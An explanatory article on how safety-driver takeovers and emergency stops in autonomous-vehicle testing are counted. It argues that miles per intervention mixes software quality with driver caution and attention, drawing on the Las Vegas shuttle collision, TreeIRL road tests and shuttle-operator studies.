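# Safety-driver takeovers and emergency stops in autonomous-vehicle testing: what intervention rates measure and how they are misread

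## What happens when a person takes over or stops a test vehicle?

Developers of self-driving cars, trucks and shuttles test them on public roads, mostly with a person on board who can take control or stop the vehicle. When that person acts, automated driving usually ends within a fraction of a second, and someone later has to decide whether and how to count the intervention. Developers have reported these counts to public authorities since the mid-2010s. Miles driven per intervention became the most quoted public measure of how good the technology is.

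An **automated driving system** is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) adds that the system must be able to do this on a sustained basis, and that it qualifies even if it works only within a limited **operational design domain**, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours its developers designed it for. The driving task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the traffic, reacting to it and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

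### Levels of automation, and why a person is aboard

Regulators in the United States borrow their terms from SAE International, an engineering society. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The most important distinction here is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car, with "partial" automation, steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the driver supervises throughout and remains responsible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* says the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning".

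From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while engaged. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to respond to a request to intervene. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, an older summary sheet, defines this request as a notification that the person should promptly begin or resume driving. A Level 4 system must handle the driving even if nobody responds, according to the older SAE wording in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*. Level 5 extends this to every road and all conditions that a human driver could handle.

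SAE International assigns automation levels by the roles that designers intend for the person and the machine, whatever the two actually do. A Level 4 prototype with a watchful person behind the wheel therefore has a different level from a Level 2 car with an attentive owner, even though the two look much alike. Likewise, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Under *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2026 rules of California's Department of Motor Vehicles, an autonomous test vehicle still counts as one when a person monitors it and stands ready to drive.

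Test vehicles carry a driver because nobody yet knows how well the software drives. In California, a manufacturer must first test under controlled conditions that resemble the intended operational design domain, and then on public roads with a test driver. It can apply to test without a driver only after 50,000 miles of testing with one on public roads (500,000 for heavy trucks). Until then, the test driver handles failures of the automation that a finished Level 4 system would have to handle itself. After a failure, either the person continues driving or the vehicle reaches a **minimal risk condition**, a stable stopped state used when the trip cannot safely continue.

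### How automated driving ends abruptly

Sometimes the system detects a fault in itself, such as a sensor that stops sending data or a computed position that no longer fits the map. The software then alerts the person and hands over control, or it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. It does this at thresholds that engineers chose beforehand. The log typically contains a fault code, the time of the alert and the time the person began to drive.

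A driver can also act without any alert, turning the wheel or pressing a pedal because they dislike what the car is doing or expect to dislike what it does next. This switches off automated mode. Such an intervention, in which a person starts to steer, brake or accelerate the vehicle, is called a **takeover**. The log records details such as pedal pressure, steering torque, speed and the time of the mode change, but it includes the driver's reason only if the driver adds it, by voice or on a form at the end of the run.

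Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, call these endings automatic and manual disengagement. In their definition, a manual disengagement occurs when the driver *believes* that immediate manual control is necessary to prevent a dangerous situation. The driver may have had only a second to form that belief, and it may be wrong. Automatic disengagement, on their account, covers both broken parts and situations in which the system cannot choose an action.

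The remaining possibility is an **emergency stop**, an abrupt halt. A person may trigger it by pressing a stop control, or the vehicle may brake hard by itself. SAE leaves the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars out of its levels because it acts only for a moment and does not take over the driving. In a Level 3 to 5 vehicle, however, avoiding crashes is part of the automated driving system's task. A test car that brakes hard for a child and then drives on has therefore stayed in automated mode, and nobody has overridden it. A log that flags every instance of hard braking will record this event alongside stops triggered by a person, so an analyst has to look for the button signal to separate them.

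An **intervention** is any act by which a person overrides the automated driving system. The two main kinds are takeovers and operator-triggered emergency stops. A **disengagement** is a logged or reported end of automated driving. A handover after a sensor fault is a disengagement but not an intervention, because the person responded to the system rather than overriding it. Published counts often mix interventions and disengagements.

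### The safety driver and the onboard operator

A **safety driver** is a trained person in the driver's seat who watches a test vehicle and can take control immediately. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the basis for the new rules, lists three things the driver watches: the traffic around the vehicle, the response of the steering and brakes, and how the automated driving system reacts to its surroundings. This work takes as much attention as driving but involves very little movement.

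California therefore restricts who may be a test driver. The driver needs a licence held for at least three years, no more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone, and ten years without a conviction for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Training must include behind-the-wheel lessons on what the system can and cannot do, taught by someone experienced with it, and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. Similar best-practice guidance from AVSC (2019), a consortium of vehicle makers, covers the selection, training and periodic re-evaluation of test drivers. According to Autonomous Vehicle International's *OEMs collaborate to develop automated vehicle safety driver procedures* (2019), this guidance makes safe operation the test driver's sole responsibility. Typing up the reasons for a takeover while the car is moving would conflict with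 that responsibility, so the explanation may have to wait until the driver's memory has faded a little.

Many automated shuttles have no driver's seat. The person aboard, here called the **onboard operator**, can stop the vehicle but cannot drive it in the ordinary way. A collision in Las Vegas on 8 November 2017, the first day a small Navya shuttle carried passengers there, showed how much this limits the operator. The federal accident report, NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019), describes a vehicle without a steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator. The operator greeted passengers, started the automated run, worked the doors and reported errors to a control centre in France. Two emergency stop buttons on the wall shut off the motor, applied three types of brakes and switched on the hazard lights. To control the shuttle's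 movement in any other way, the operator needed a hand-held controller, which staff used to move the shuttle around the yard or steer it past a parked vehicle. The controller was in an enclosed storage space at one end of the cabin.

A delivery truck was backing across the street ahead of the shuttle. The shuttle's sensors detected it at 45 metres, and the shuttle began to slow at 30. Its software was set to stop 3 metres from any obstacle. At 3.1 metres, with the shuttle moving at about half a mile an hour, the operator pressed a stop button. He later told investigators that he did so as a precaution. Pressing it can hardly have changed where the shuttle stopped. The truck kept backing up while the operator and passengers waved at its driver, and its front tyre struck the shuttle eleven seconds after the shuttle had stopped. Nobody was hurt. The operator had thought of switching to manual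 mode, but he had very little time, and company policy did not treat manual mode as an emergency measure.

The NTSB identified the truck driver's actions as the probable cause, because the driver had backed up expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away. It named as a contributing factor that the shuttle's operator was not in a position to take manual control. The horn was also on the controller. Keolis, the company that ran the shuttle, later told its operators to keep the controller at hand throughout each trip.

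A person who takes over a test vehicle can do anything a driver can, including brake gently, swerve, reverse, speed up to clear a junction, or pull in somewhere better. A stop button only halts the vehicle where it is. Pressing it is quick, takes little skill, and suits a slow vehicle with something in front of it. But stopping doesn't protect against an approaching hazard, and at higher speeds it can knock over standing passengers or surprise whoever is following.

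The records of the Las Vegas collision were unusually good because two onboard computers stored sensor data, video and the mode of operation for at least twelve hours. A separate camera installed by Keolis saved only short clips around critical events, such as a 9 mph drop in speed within one second. The shuttle stopped too gently to trigger this camera, but the operator triggered it when he slapped the window with his palm to get the truck driver's attention.

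### One event in three records

Suppose a test car is travelling at 25 mph along a street lined with parked cars when a hatchback edges out of a side street on the right. The automated driving system has tracked the hatchback for more than a second and is already reducing power, but too slightly for anyone aboard to feel. The safety driver suddenly sees the hatchback's bonnet and brakes, which switches off automated mode. The hatchback stops at the line, and the test car stops some way short of it. The driver then re-engages the system and the run continues.

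The fault log shows zero events because no component failed. The safety driver's note at the end of the shift reads "car pulling out, braked to be safe", and whoever tallies the notes will count one event. The company's annual report may or may not include it. Until 2026, California's legal definition, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered detected failures and cases where safe operation required the driver to take immediate manual control, so someone at the company had to decide whether safety required her to take over.

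After a takeover, an engineer may run a **counterfactual simulation**, which replays the logged event to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. If the simulation indicates that the car would have stopped in time, one company might leave the event out, while another might keep it because the driver judged in good faith that she had to act. Bloomfield and colleagues note that some manufacturers omit manual disengagements they consider unnecessary. Under the 2026 rules, the California DMV asks only about takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation of the system, so a takeover that involved neither would not need to be reported.

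If the simulation is right, the driver made a **precautionary intervention**, meaning that the system would have handled the situation without her. If a crash or another defined harmful outcome would have followed without her braking, it was a **necessary intervention**. If she had been looking elsewhere while the system failed to slow down, it would have been a **missed intervention**, in which the person should have acted but did not, or acted too late. Counts of interventions don't include missed ones because nobody intervened.

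### Miles per intervention

The usual way to summarise many such events is to divide the miles driven in automated mode by the number of interventions counted. If the invented car covers 600 automated miles in a month and the driver's notes list six takeovers, then

600 miles ÷ 6 interventions = 100 miles per intervention.

If the annual report keeps only two of the six, the same month of driving yields 300, even though the car, the streets and the driver's behaviour are unchanged.

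Developers use miles per disengagement to track their own progress. Consumer Watchdog's *Look What’s Making Self-Driving Cars Freak Out* reproduces a report from Drive.ai, a start-up that tested seven cars in California and reported an improvement from 3 miles per disengagement in August 2016 to 110 in November 2017. Over the whole period, it drove 6,572 miles with 151 disengagements, or about 44 miles per disengagement. The individual disengagements are more directly useful to engineers than the ratio, because each one marks a stretch of driving worth examining. Another developer in the same collection wrote that its engineers use the data to refine the software.

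Regulators want the numbers too. The U.S. Department of Transportation analysed California's disengagement reports for 2022 and 2023 in a study of automated-vehicle crashes. A manufacturer that applies to the California DMV for a driverless testing permit must submit its automated miles and the number of system failures in the preceding year, which together give a similar ratio. Investors presumably look at the disengagement rate as well, because private companies publish little else that allows a comparison. The press began using the reports early. Fortune (2016) noted that Google's cars had been in 17 accidents and at fault in none, then turned to the company's annual disengagement report for "a clearer picture of how dependable Google’s software is".

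## What does an intervention rate measure?

A disengagement rate depends on the safety driver as well as the car. The driver has to notice what the car is doing and decide to step in, and that decision depends partly on what her employer has told her about when to act. The same car on the same streets would produce different counts with a nervous driver, an inattentive one, and one told to wait. But like Fortune, companies have treated disengagement reports as a description of the software. When Waymo (2019) announced that its California rate had halved, to one disengagement per 11,017 miles, it said that such reports help the state understand "how well a self-driving car is doing its job".

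### A model with three quantities

A small model separates these influences. It uses three quantities:

- *h* is the number of dangerous situations per mile that the automated driving system would not resolve. Without a person's help, each would end in a crash or another defined harmful outcome, such as running a red light.
- *s* is the share of those situations in which the safety driver acts in time.
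- *f* is the number of precautionary interventions per mile.

The driver makes *hs* necessary interventions per mile and *f* precautionary ones. The log contains both, so

observed intervention rate = *hs* + *f*

and miles per intervention is 1 ÷ (*hs* + *f*). The share of interventions that were necessary is

necessary share = *hs* ÷ (*hs* + *f*)

and the driver misses the rest of the dangers:

missed dangers per mile = *h*(1 − *s*).

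*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) uses the same product. It treats the test vehicle and its supervisor as one system, whose failure rate includes the rate at which the automation fails multiplied by the rate at which the supervisor fails to cope.

Other road users have most reason to care about *h*(1 − *s*), the dangers that get past both the software and the driver. Anyone deciding whether to remove the driver needs to know *h*. Nobody can calculate either quantity from the published rate, because it gives one equation for three unknowns.

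Suppose a programme reports one intervention per 1,000 miles. If all of its interventions were precautionary and its drivers missed nothing, *h* would be zero. If its drivers caught only half of the dangers and never intervened needlessly, the cars would be meeting an unresolved danger every 500 miles. An upper limit on *h* requires a lower limit on *s*, which is hard to establish. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that some dangerous situations go unrecognised by both the vehicle and the driver and end harmlessly by luck. If a car runs a red light at an empty junction while its driver is looking elsewhere, the event may never be counted.

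The model simplifies in several ways. The log includes interventions in which the driver braked too late to prevent anything, and a driver who swerves too hard can cause a crash that the software would have avoided. The term *h* depends on the roads as well as the software. Bloomfield and colleagues note that driving mainly on controlled-access highways is likely to produce fewer disengagements than driving on crowded city streets. Disengagement figures such as Waymo's also include handovers that the system requests, which would need a fourth term in the equation. Engineers can change that term by adjusting the threshold at which the system requests a handover. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, Google set its thresholds conservatively in 2015 because it wanted the data.

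### Two programmes with the same rate

The following two programmes are invented. All figures are per 10,000 miles except the percentages and the miles per intervention.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers the system would not resolve (*h*) | 1 | 8 |
| Share the driver catches (*s*) | 95% | 90% |
| Necessary interventions (*hs*) | 0.95 | 7.2 |
| Precautionary interventions (*f*) | 9 | 2.75 |
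| **Observed interventions (*hs* + *f*)** | **9.95** | **9.95** |
| Miles per intervention | 1,005 | 1,005 |
| Necessary share | 9.5% | 72% |
| Missed dangers, *h*(1 − *s*) | 0.05 | 0.8 |

Both companies would publish the same figure, 1,005 miles per intervention. Without drivers, B's cars would meet eight times as many unresolved dangers per mile as A's. Even with drivers aboard, B's programme is more dangerous. Its drivers miss one danger every 12,500 miles, sixteen times as often as A's, who miss one every 200,000. The cars account for a factor of eight, and the remaining factor of two arises because B's drivers miss 10% of dangers and A's miss 5%.

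A driver who acts on slight suspicion will tend to catch more of the real dangers but also make more unnecessary stops. A manager who looked only at the share of interventions that were necessary might therefore draw the wrong lesson. More than 90% of the interventions in programme A were unnecessary, which makes its drivers look jumpy and B's look well calibrated. If A told its drivers to hold back, *f* would fall, but *s* might fall too.

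Real programmes can estimate the necessary share by replaying their takeovers in simulation. Google did this early on with 69 takeovers its drivers had made for safety reasons. Fortune reported that in 13 of them, or 19%, the driver had prevented contact with another object. If contact is the harm that counts and the simulator was right, Google's share was closer to A's than to B's, although *s* is still unknown.

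### Why a rate can fall

A third invented programme starts with 10 interventions per 10,000 miles and reports 7.3 a year later. Its miles per intervention have risen from 1,000 to 1,370, and the company announces a 37% improvement. Each of the changes below would produce that result. The figures for *h*, *f*, interventions and missed dangers are again per 10,000 miles.

| What changed | *h* | *s* | *f* | Interventions | Missed dangers |
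|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 90% | 5.5 | 10.0 | 0.5 |
| The system improved | 2 | 90% | 5.5 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Drivers came to trust it | 5 | 90% | 2.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Drivers watched less | 5 | 60% | 4.3 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Supervisors told drivers to wait longer | 5 | 80% | 3.3 | 7.3 | 1.0 |

The published intervention rate is the same whether the system improved, which cuts missed dangers by more than half, or the drivers stopped paying attention, which quadruples them.

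Bloomfield and colleagues warn that disengagements may become rarer as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if the system hasn't changed. In the table, this does no harm because drivers give up only takeovers that the car never needed. But a driver has to decide whether to take over before she knows how the situation will end, so if she trusts the car more, she will probably also wait too long to take over in some situations that are dangerous.

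Instructions to drivers can affect the intervention rate just as much. The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* describes test drivers whose supervisors told them they had taken over too soon, even when the situation had become uncomfortable. John Bernal, a former test driver, said he was trained to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking hard. Waiting lets engineers see what the software does next, and it removes many precautionary interventions from the count. It also leaves the driver less time if the car fails to recover, so *s* is likely to fall. If a company reacts to a crash by telling its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, its reported rate will get worse even though its testing is safer.

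These changes also affect one another. Zhao and colleagues argue that better software most likely makes drivers worse at stepping in when needed, because they follow the situation less closely or are slower to believe that the car needs help. In the third programme, suppose that *h* falls from 5 to 2 but *s* also falls, from 90% to 75%. The rate drops to 7.0, but the drivers still miss 0.5 dangers per 10,000 miles. If *s* fell any further, testing the better car would be more dangerous than testing the old one. Koopman and Osyk call this effect counter-intuitive and conclude that the safety case for a test programme has to cover how well people can supervise the vehicle's particular pattern of failures.

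A large improvement can also leave the rate almost unchanged. Suppose the engineers in programme A cut unresolved dangers tenfold, from 1 to 0.1 per 10,000 miles, while the drivers behave as before. Necessary interventions fall from 0.95 to 0.095, and the observed total falls from 9.95 to 9.095. Miles per intervention rise from 1,005 to 1,100, which could easily happen by chance in a count of about ten events. In programme B, the same tenfold cut would reduce the total to 3.47 and nearly triple the miles per intervention.

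As long as *s* and *f* stay constant, the rule is simple:

percentage fall in the rate = percentage fall in *h* × necessary share.

For A, that is 90% × 9.5%, or about 8.6%. The rate is therefore more sensitive to engineering progress when more of the interventions are necessary. As a system improves, *hs* shrinks towards zero and the rate approaches *f*, so late in a successful programme it mostly reflects how cautious the drivers are.

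This gives companies an awkward incentive, because lowering *h* takes years of engineering, whereas a memo to the drivers can lower *f*, and *s* along with it. Zhao and colleagues write that treating disengagements per mile as a safety indicator is wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because it misleads and partly because it encourages developers to improve the number instead of the vehicle. They write that using the data properly in a safety argument would require assessing how the learned software, the drivers' ability to supervise it and any separate safety subsystems change together.

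### Why engineers count interventions anyway

Interventions are still worth counting for the data they provide, whether or not their rate measures safety. In the report covered by Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements* (2017), Waymo said that its objective during testing was "not to minimize disengagements" but to gather as much data as possible while operating safely.

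Supervised tests produce few crashes because the driver is there to prevent them. In programme A, the drivers make 199 interventions for every danger they miss. A developer who waited for crashes would learn very slowly and put other people at risk. Despite their criticism, Zhao and colleagues accept that many disengagements are near misses, and that studying them can show how far a system is from its safety target and reveal flaws before they cause accidents. They also fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and recommend such forecasts for planning future road tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe enough. A single software update can break the trend, and the forecast will not reflect this until the next failures occur.

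Takeovers also help engineers locate faults, because the sensor data around each one often show why the driver took over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), which studies cars with driver assistance rather than test vehicles, examines the five seconds before and the five seconds after the assistance switches off. It measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, the closing speed and the time to collision, which is how long the gap would last if neither vehicle changed speed. When the driver brakes, it compares the braking with what the gap and closing speed required. Engineers could use the same comparison to tell whether the software responded late or the driver braked harder than necessary.

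Even a few takeovers can be informative. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a large pretrained model planned the path of a slow-moving vehicle and a safety driver took over seven times. A rater who did not know which controller or run each takeover came from classified them by cause. Four came from errors in the model's plan, one from a stale command the vehicle was still following, and two from external causes. Two of the plan errors occurred under each of the two controllers, which suggests that the fault lay in the plans themselves. The stale command occurred under the controller that holds its last command. Seven takeovers over a short distance would make miles per takeover almost meaningless, but the researchers still learned from the classifications which parts to work on.

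Once engineers find a fault, they can fix it in every car. According to Fortune, Google tested each software fix over many miles of simulated driving, then on the road, and sent it to the whole fleet after a review. A precautionary intervention may be nearly as useful for finding faults as a necessary one, because the driver may have been wrong about the danger but right that the car was braking later than it should.

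### Takeovers in the TreeIRL road tests

Road tests by the self-driving car developer Motional show how much more informative takeovers are when a company sorts them by type. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared four planners, the part of the software that decides how the car should move next. All four ran on Hyundai Ioniq 5 test cars on public roads in Las Vegas.

DriveIRL uses a neural network trained on human driving to pick the most human-looking trajectory from a standard set. DriveIRL-Safe does the same after removing trajectories that seem likely to end in a collision. MCTS (Monte Carlo tree search) explores many sequences of small changes in acceleration and predicts where each would lead. TreeIRL uses the tree search to propose trajectories and the learned network to choose among them.

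Each car carried an experienced safety driver and a test engineer. Tomov and colleagues did not use collisions as a measure on the road because, they reasoned, the driver would always take over before one happened. This amounts to assuming that *s* was 100%, which is reasonable for 536 miles of close supervision but should not be extended to a large fleet. They counted safety takeovers, meaning those in response to unsafe behaviour by the vehicle, and reported three types separately: takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, to avoid a traffic-light violation, and to avoid a collision with a vehicle cutting in. The counts below are calculated from the published mileages and miles per event.

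| | DriveIRL | DriveIRL-Safe | MCTS | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated miles | 64.3 | 87.9 | 115.8 | 268.4 |
| Safety takeovers | 45 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| **Miles per safety takeover** | **1.43** | **6.76** | **7.68** | **17.89** |
| Takeovers for the vehicle ahead | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Takeovers at traffic lights | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Takeovers for cut-ins | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

TreeIRL did best overall, with about 12.5 times as many miles per safety takeover as DriveIRL. Tomov and colleagues describe its safety as almost a hundred times better, but only the takeovers for the vehicle ahead support a claim of that size. DriveIRL needed one every 2.57 miles, while TreeIRL needed none in 268.4 miles. At traffic lights, TreeIRL's advantage was about eightfold.

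The two planners were much closer in simulation, where DriveIRL averaged 0.05 front collisions per run over 717 scenarios and TreeIRL averaged 0.03. Tomov and colleagues attribute part of the difference between simulation and road to the safety drivers, who may take over when the car seems unsafe even if no collision would follow. The researchers replayed the takeovers in simulation and found that a substantial number were of this kind, so much of the road-test count was *f* rather than *hs*.

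The way the planners drove probably explains much of the difference in precautionary takeovers, since all four ran in the same city, in the same model of car, with experienced safety drivers. In one cut-in illustrated in the paper, DriveIRL slowed too little and the driver took over. Tomov and colleagues defend takeovers as a measure of *perceived* safety, which they consider closer to what a passenger experiences. This defence is fair, but it doesn't show that takeovers measure actual safety. A planner that always brakes late but always stops in time would do badly on this measure, and one that drives smoothly except for a rare, serious error would do well in a test of a few hundred miles.

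Other events that the crew flagged by hand raise a similar problem. In tests of DriveIRL, the crew recorded 13 instances of harsh, uncomfortable braking, and a classifier trained on human labels found 15 in the car's motion logs. For mild discomfort, the crew recorded 20 instances and the classifier found one. Some of the disagreement may be because they drew the line between mild and harsh braking differently, but the crew still recorded about twice as many instances in total.

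The separate categories are more useful to an engineer than the overall rate. At most 4 of TreeIRL's 15 safety takeovers belong to the three types in the table, all of them at traffic lights. The other 11 or more happened for different reasons, so a team that wanted to improve on 17.89 miles per takeover would first have to find out what those reasons were.

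## Why do people stop vehicles that would have coped?

A safety driver who brakes for a hazard the car would have handled has usually made a sensible decision. She had to choose before she knew how the situation would end, and a needless stop does far less harm than a crash. A short calculation shows how much caution this difference justifies.

### The threshold for stepping in

Let *c* be the cost of a needless stop, such as lost test time and the annoyance of whoever is following. Let *L* be the cost of a crash that nobody prevents, and *p* the chance that a crash will follow if the driver does nothing. Assume for now that stepping in always works. If she steps in, the cost is *c*. If she waits, the cost is *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. Stepping in is therefore the better choice whenever

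*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*.

If a crash is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, the driver should intervene as soon as the chance of a crash exceeds 0.1%. Of 1,000 interventions made exactly at that threshold, an average of 999 would be unnecessary, even though every one would be justified.

Many interventions happen when *p* is well above the threshold, because some dangers are obvious. The share of interventions that are necessary is the average of *p* over all interventions. Suppose drivers intervene 1,000 times: 900 when the chance of a crash is 0.2%, 90 when it is 5%, and 10 when it is 60%. They prevent 1.8 + 4.5 + 6 = 12.3 crashes on average, so about 1.2% of the interventions are necessary.

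Suppose the company tells its drivers not to stop in the 900 doubtful cases. The share of stops that are necessary rises to 10.5%, which looks like much better judgement, but about two more crashes happen. If a crash costs 1,000 times as much as a stop, those crashes cost 1,800*c*, twice the 900*c* that the company saves by stopping less often. The 19% share that Google found when it replayed its early takeovers is also an average, so it does not show how small a risk its drivers would act on.

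If stepping in prevents only a fraction *q* of the crashes, the threshold rises to *c*/(*qL*). A measure that works half the time is worth taking only when the chance of a crash is at least 0.2%, rather than 0.1%. This matters when an onboard operator's only quick option is a stop button, as in the Las Vegas collision.

The driver's incentives may also differ from the company's. The company loses some test data when she takes over needlessly, but she loses almost nothing. A crash could injure her, and other people may blame her for it. She therefore has reason to take over more readily than her employer would like, unless her supervisors criticise early takeovers, as former Tesla test drivers said theirs did.

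### Judging the risk from the driver's seat

The threshold is hard to apply because the driver has to estimate *p* within a second or so. She can see the road and feel how the car moves, but she usually can't tell what the software is about to do. A car that has detected the hazard and is set to brake in half a second looks the same to her as one that has missed it. In the earlier hatchback example, the system had already begun to reduce power, but too gently for anyone to feel.

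Waiting would help a safety driver tell whether the vehicle will cope, but at 25 mph it covers 5.6 metres in half a second. If she needs those metres to stop, she has to decide without the extra information.

Experience does little to correct a safety driver's caution, because when she stops the car needlessly, she doesn't see that it would have coped. She finds out only if an engineer replays the event and tells her the result.

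### Safety drivers watching a human driver

Some of the evidence about safety drivers comes from cars that had no automated driving system. At Vay, a Berlin company, people drive cars from an office, using a steering wheel, pedals and three screens showing video from the car. During a remote driver's early months, a safety driver sits in the car and can take over by touching a pedal or moving the steering wheel. Hans, who works for Vay, and Adamy analysed 183 of these interventions in *Learning from Disengagements* (2025).

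The study covers 25 remote drivers who had completed Vay's training and drove 14,292 km on public roads in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. They drove in daylight and dry weather, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph. There was an average of one intervention every 78 km. Hans and Adamy used video of each drive to sort the interventions by the remote driver's error. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

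| Remote driver's error | Interventions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not react in time to other road users or obstacles | 69 | 38% |
| Left the lane | 41 | 22% |
| Braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light | 35 | 19% |
| Misjudged a light that was changing to red | 14 | 8% |
| Other | 24 | 13% |

Vay's safety drivers knew more than most safety drivers about what the car would do next, because the remote drivers told them. They also had broad instructions to take over when the remote driver departed from the announced intention, broke a traffic rule or created a *potentially* unsafe situation. A safety driver who follows such instructions will often step in when the chance of a crash is small.

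Even when safety drivers knew that the car was supposed to stop, they still had to judge whether it would. Among remote drivers with less than 200 km of experience, 27 interventions followed late braking for a sign or light. In 25 of them, the remote driver had recognised the sign or light and said so aloud, but then did not brake adequately.

A human was driving remotely, so faults in automated driving software cannot explain these interventions, and the study comes close to isolating the safety driver's judgement. But Hans and Adamy kept only cases in which the safety driver responded appropriately to a remote driver's mistake, and excluded those caused by technical failures or other road users' misbehaviour. The 183 cases therefore can't show how often Vay's safety drivers intervened without good reason. Even in these cases, they leave open whether the mistake would have led to danger.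 Of the 69 interventions for other road users or obstacles, 61% happened below 6 mph, when the car could have stopped within a very short distance.

Interventions per 100 km fell steeply over a remote driver's first 400 km and then levelled off. For late reactions to other road users and obstacles, the published figures work out to one intervention every 84 km among drivers with less than 200 km of experience, and one every 933 km among those with 500 to 800 km. Hans and Adamy attribute the decline to learning, which is plausible because each case involved a visible mistake. However, only 16 of the 25 drivers contributed to the most experienced group, and they may have been better from the start. The safety drivers may also have grown more patient with colleagues they trusted, which the study did not measure.

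### Distrust of new software

Researchers identified lack of trust as a cause of takeovers soon after California began to publish disengagement data. Ward (2024) reviews this work in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*. Ward reports that Dixit and colleagues (2016) studied the first reports, which cover September 2014 to November 2015, and found that drivers who lacked trust in the vehicle intervened more quickly. A later analysis, with data up to 2019, found that automatic disengagements became rarer as companies drove more miles, while manual ones remained frequent. Another, using reports up to 2020, found that test drivers had initiated 80% of disengagements. The researchers attributed these to discomfort with the car's manoeuvres or to caution caused by insufficient trust.

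Distrust is often reasonable. A driver who has just received a new software version does not know how it fails, so she should assign a higher *p* to an ambiguous situation than she would with a version she has watched for months. If the new version is better, she will make more unnecessary interventions until she learns this.

The California figures are weaker evidence of drivers' motives than they seem. The 80% figure shows who ended automated driving, and a driver who did so may have been preventing a crash. The manual share can also rise without any change in trust, because engineers have fixed faults that used to trigger automatic handovers. The written explanations don't settle drivers' motives either. Ward found only 312 different descriptions among 6,584 disengagements reported for 2023, because each company tended to reuse its own template. In one description, a safety driver judged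 the vehicle too close to the edge of the road or lane, which would fit a nervous driver as well as one who correctly noticed the car drifting.

### Shuttle operators and passenger comfort

A shuttle's onboard operator also has to think about passengers, who may be standing or sitting without seat belts. This can strongly affect the number of interventions, as a pilot project in Fairfax County, Virginia, shows. *Evaluation Tools for Low-Speed Automated Vehicle (LSAV) Transit Readiness of the Area* (Hong, Klauer and colleagues, 2022) examines the project's 12-passenger EasyMile shuttle, which ran at up to 12 mph between a rail station and a shopping district, on streets with a 25 mph limit. The researchers fitted five cameras and reviewed the video around each stop and takeover in EasyMile's monthly disengagement reports from October 2020 to May 2021.

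In the project's terms, an "E-stop" was an emergency stop triggered by the vehicle. In a "soft stop", the operator brought the shuttle to a gentle halt, and in a "circumvention", the operator steered it around an obstacle by hand. The last two are interventions, though a soft stop is too gentle to be an emergency stop. The table gives braking as a fraction of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity.

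| Event | Who initiated it | Braking | Number in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-stop | Vehicle | About 0.3 *g* | 148 |
| Soft stop | Operator | 0.05 *g* | 449 |
| Circumvention | Operator | Varied | 189 |

Operators stopped the shuttle three times as often as it made an emergency stop by itself. Most of the circumventions followed one of these stops, so adding all three rows would count some situations twice.

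The difference in braking explains much of the operators' behaviour. At 0.3 *g*, an unbelted passenger who isn't holding on can slide off the seat. According to Hong and colleagues, operators learned which situations were likely to cause an E-stop and made a soft stop first. From 7 mph, a stop at 0.3 *g* takes about one second and 1.7 metres, while a stop at 0.05 *g* takes more than six seconds and 10 metres. An operator who wanted to spare the passengers a hard stop therefore had to start braking about eight metres before the shuttle needed to, when it was less certain that a parked van or a waiting pedestrian would be a problem.

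If only crashes count as harm, such a soft stop by the operator was precautionary, because the shuttle would have stopped without hitting anything anyway. But some of these stops were necessary if a passenger's fall also counts.

Over the seven months in Fairfax, soft stops became more frequent and E-stops appeared to become rarer. Operators who were learning to anticipate the shuttle's hard stops would produce both trends without any change in the software. Yet the software might seem to have improved to someone who looked only at E-stops, and to have got worse to someone who looked only at interventions. A report on an earlier shuttle project in Ann Arbor, Michigan, also found that operators intervened more as time passed, and Hong and colleagues say that the reason was not necessarily safety but passengers' comfort.

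The operators also intervened more on stretches without clear lane markings, which Hong and colleagues interpret as distrust of the system there. Where markings were clear, the shuttle made more E-stops for visible obstacles. An operator who trusts the shuttle leaves it to brake for itself, so its own hard stops appear in the data. Turns showed a similar pattern, with more soft stops near left-turn lanes and more E-stops near right-turn lanes. Hong and colleagues suggest that operators may have paid less attention during right turns because they are easier. The number of stops that the vehicle triggers therefore also depends partly on the operator.

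### Shuttles that stop for leaves and snow

Many shuttle stops come from the software rather than from a cautious operator. The vehicle's designers face the same trade-off as the driver, and they too see little harm in a needless stop at low speed. Software that cannot identify objects has to stop for anything that might be a hazard. *WATonoBus* (2023), a paper on an all-weather shuttle, describes two earlier projects with this problem. Buses in Oslo could not distinguish between objects. At Aalto University in Finland, snowflakes, heavy rain and even flying leaves caused frequent emergency stops for a shuttle that carried 522 passengers over 365 km in 29 days.

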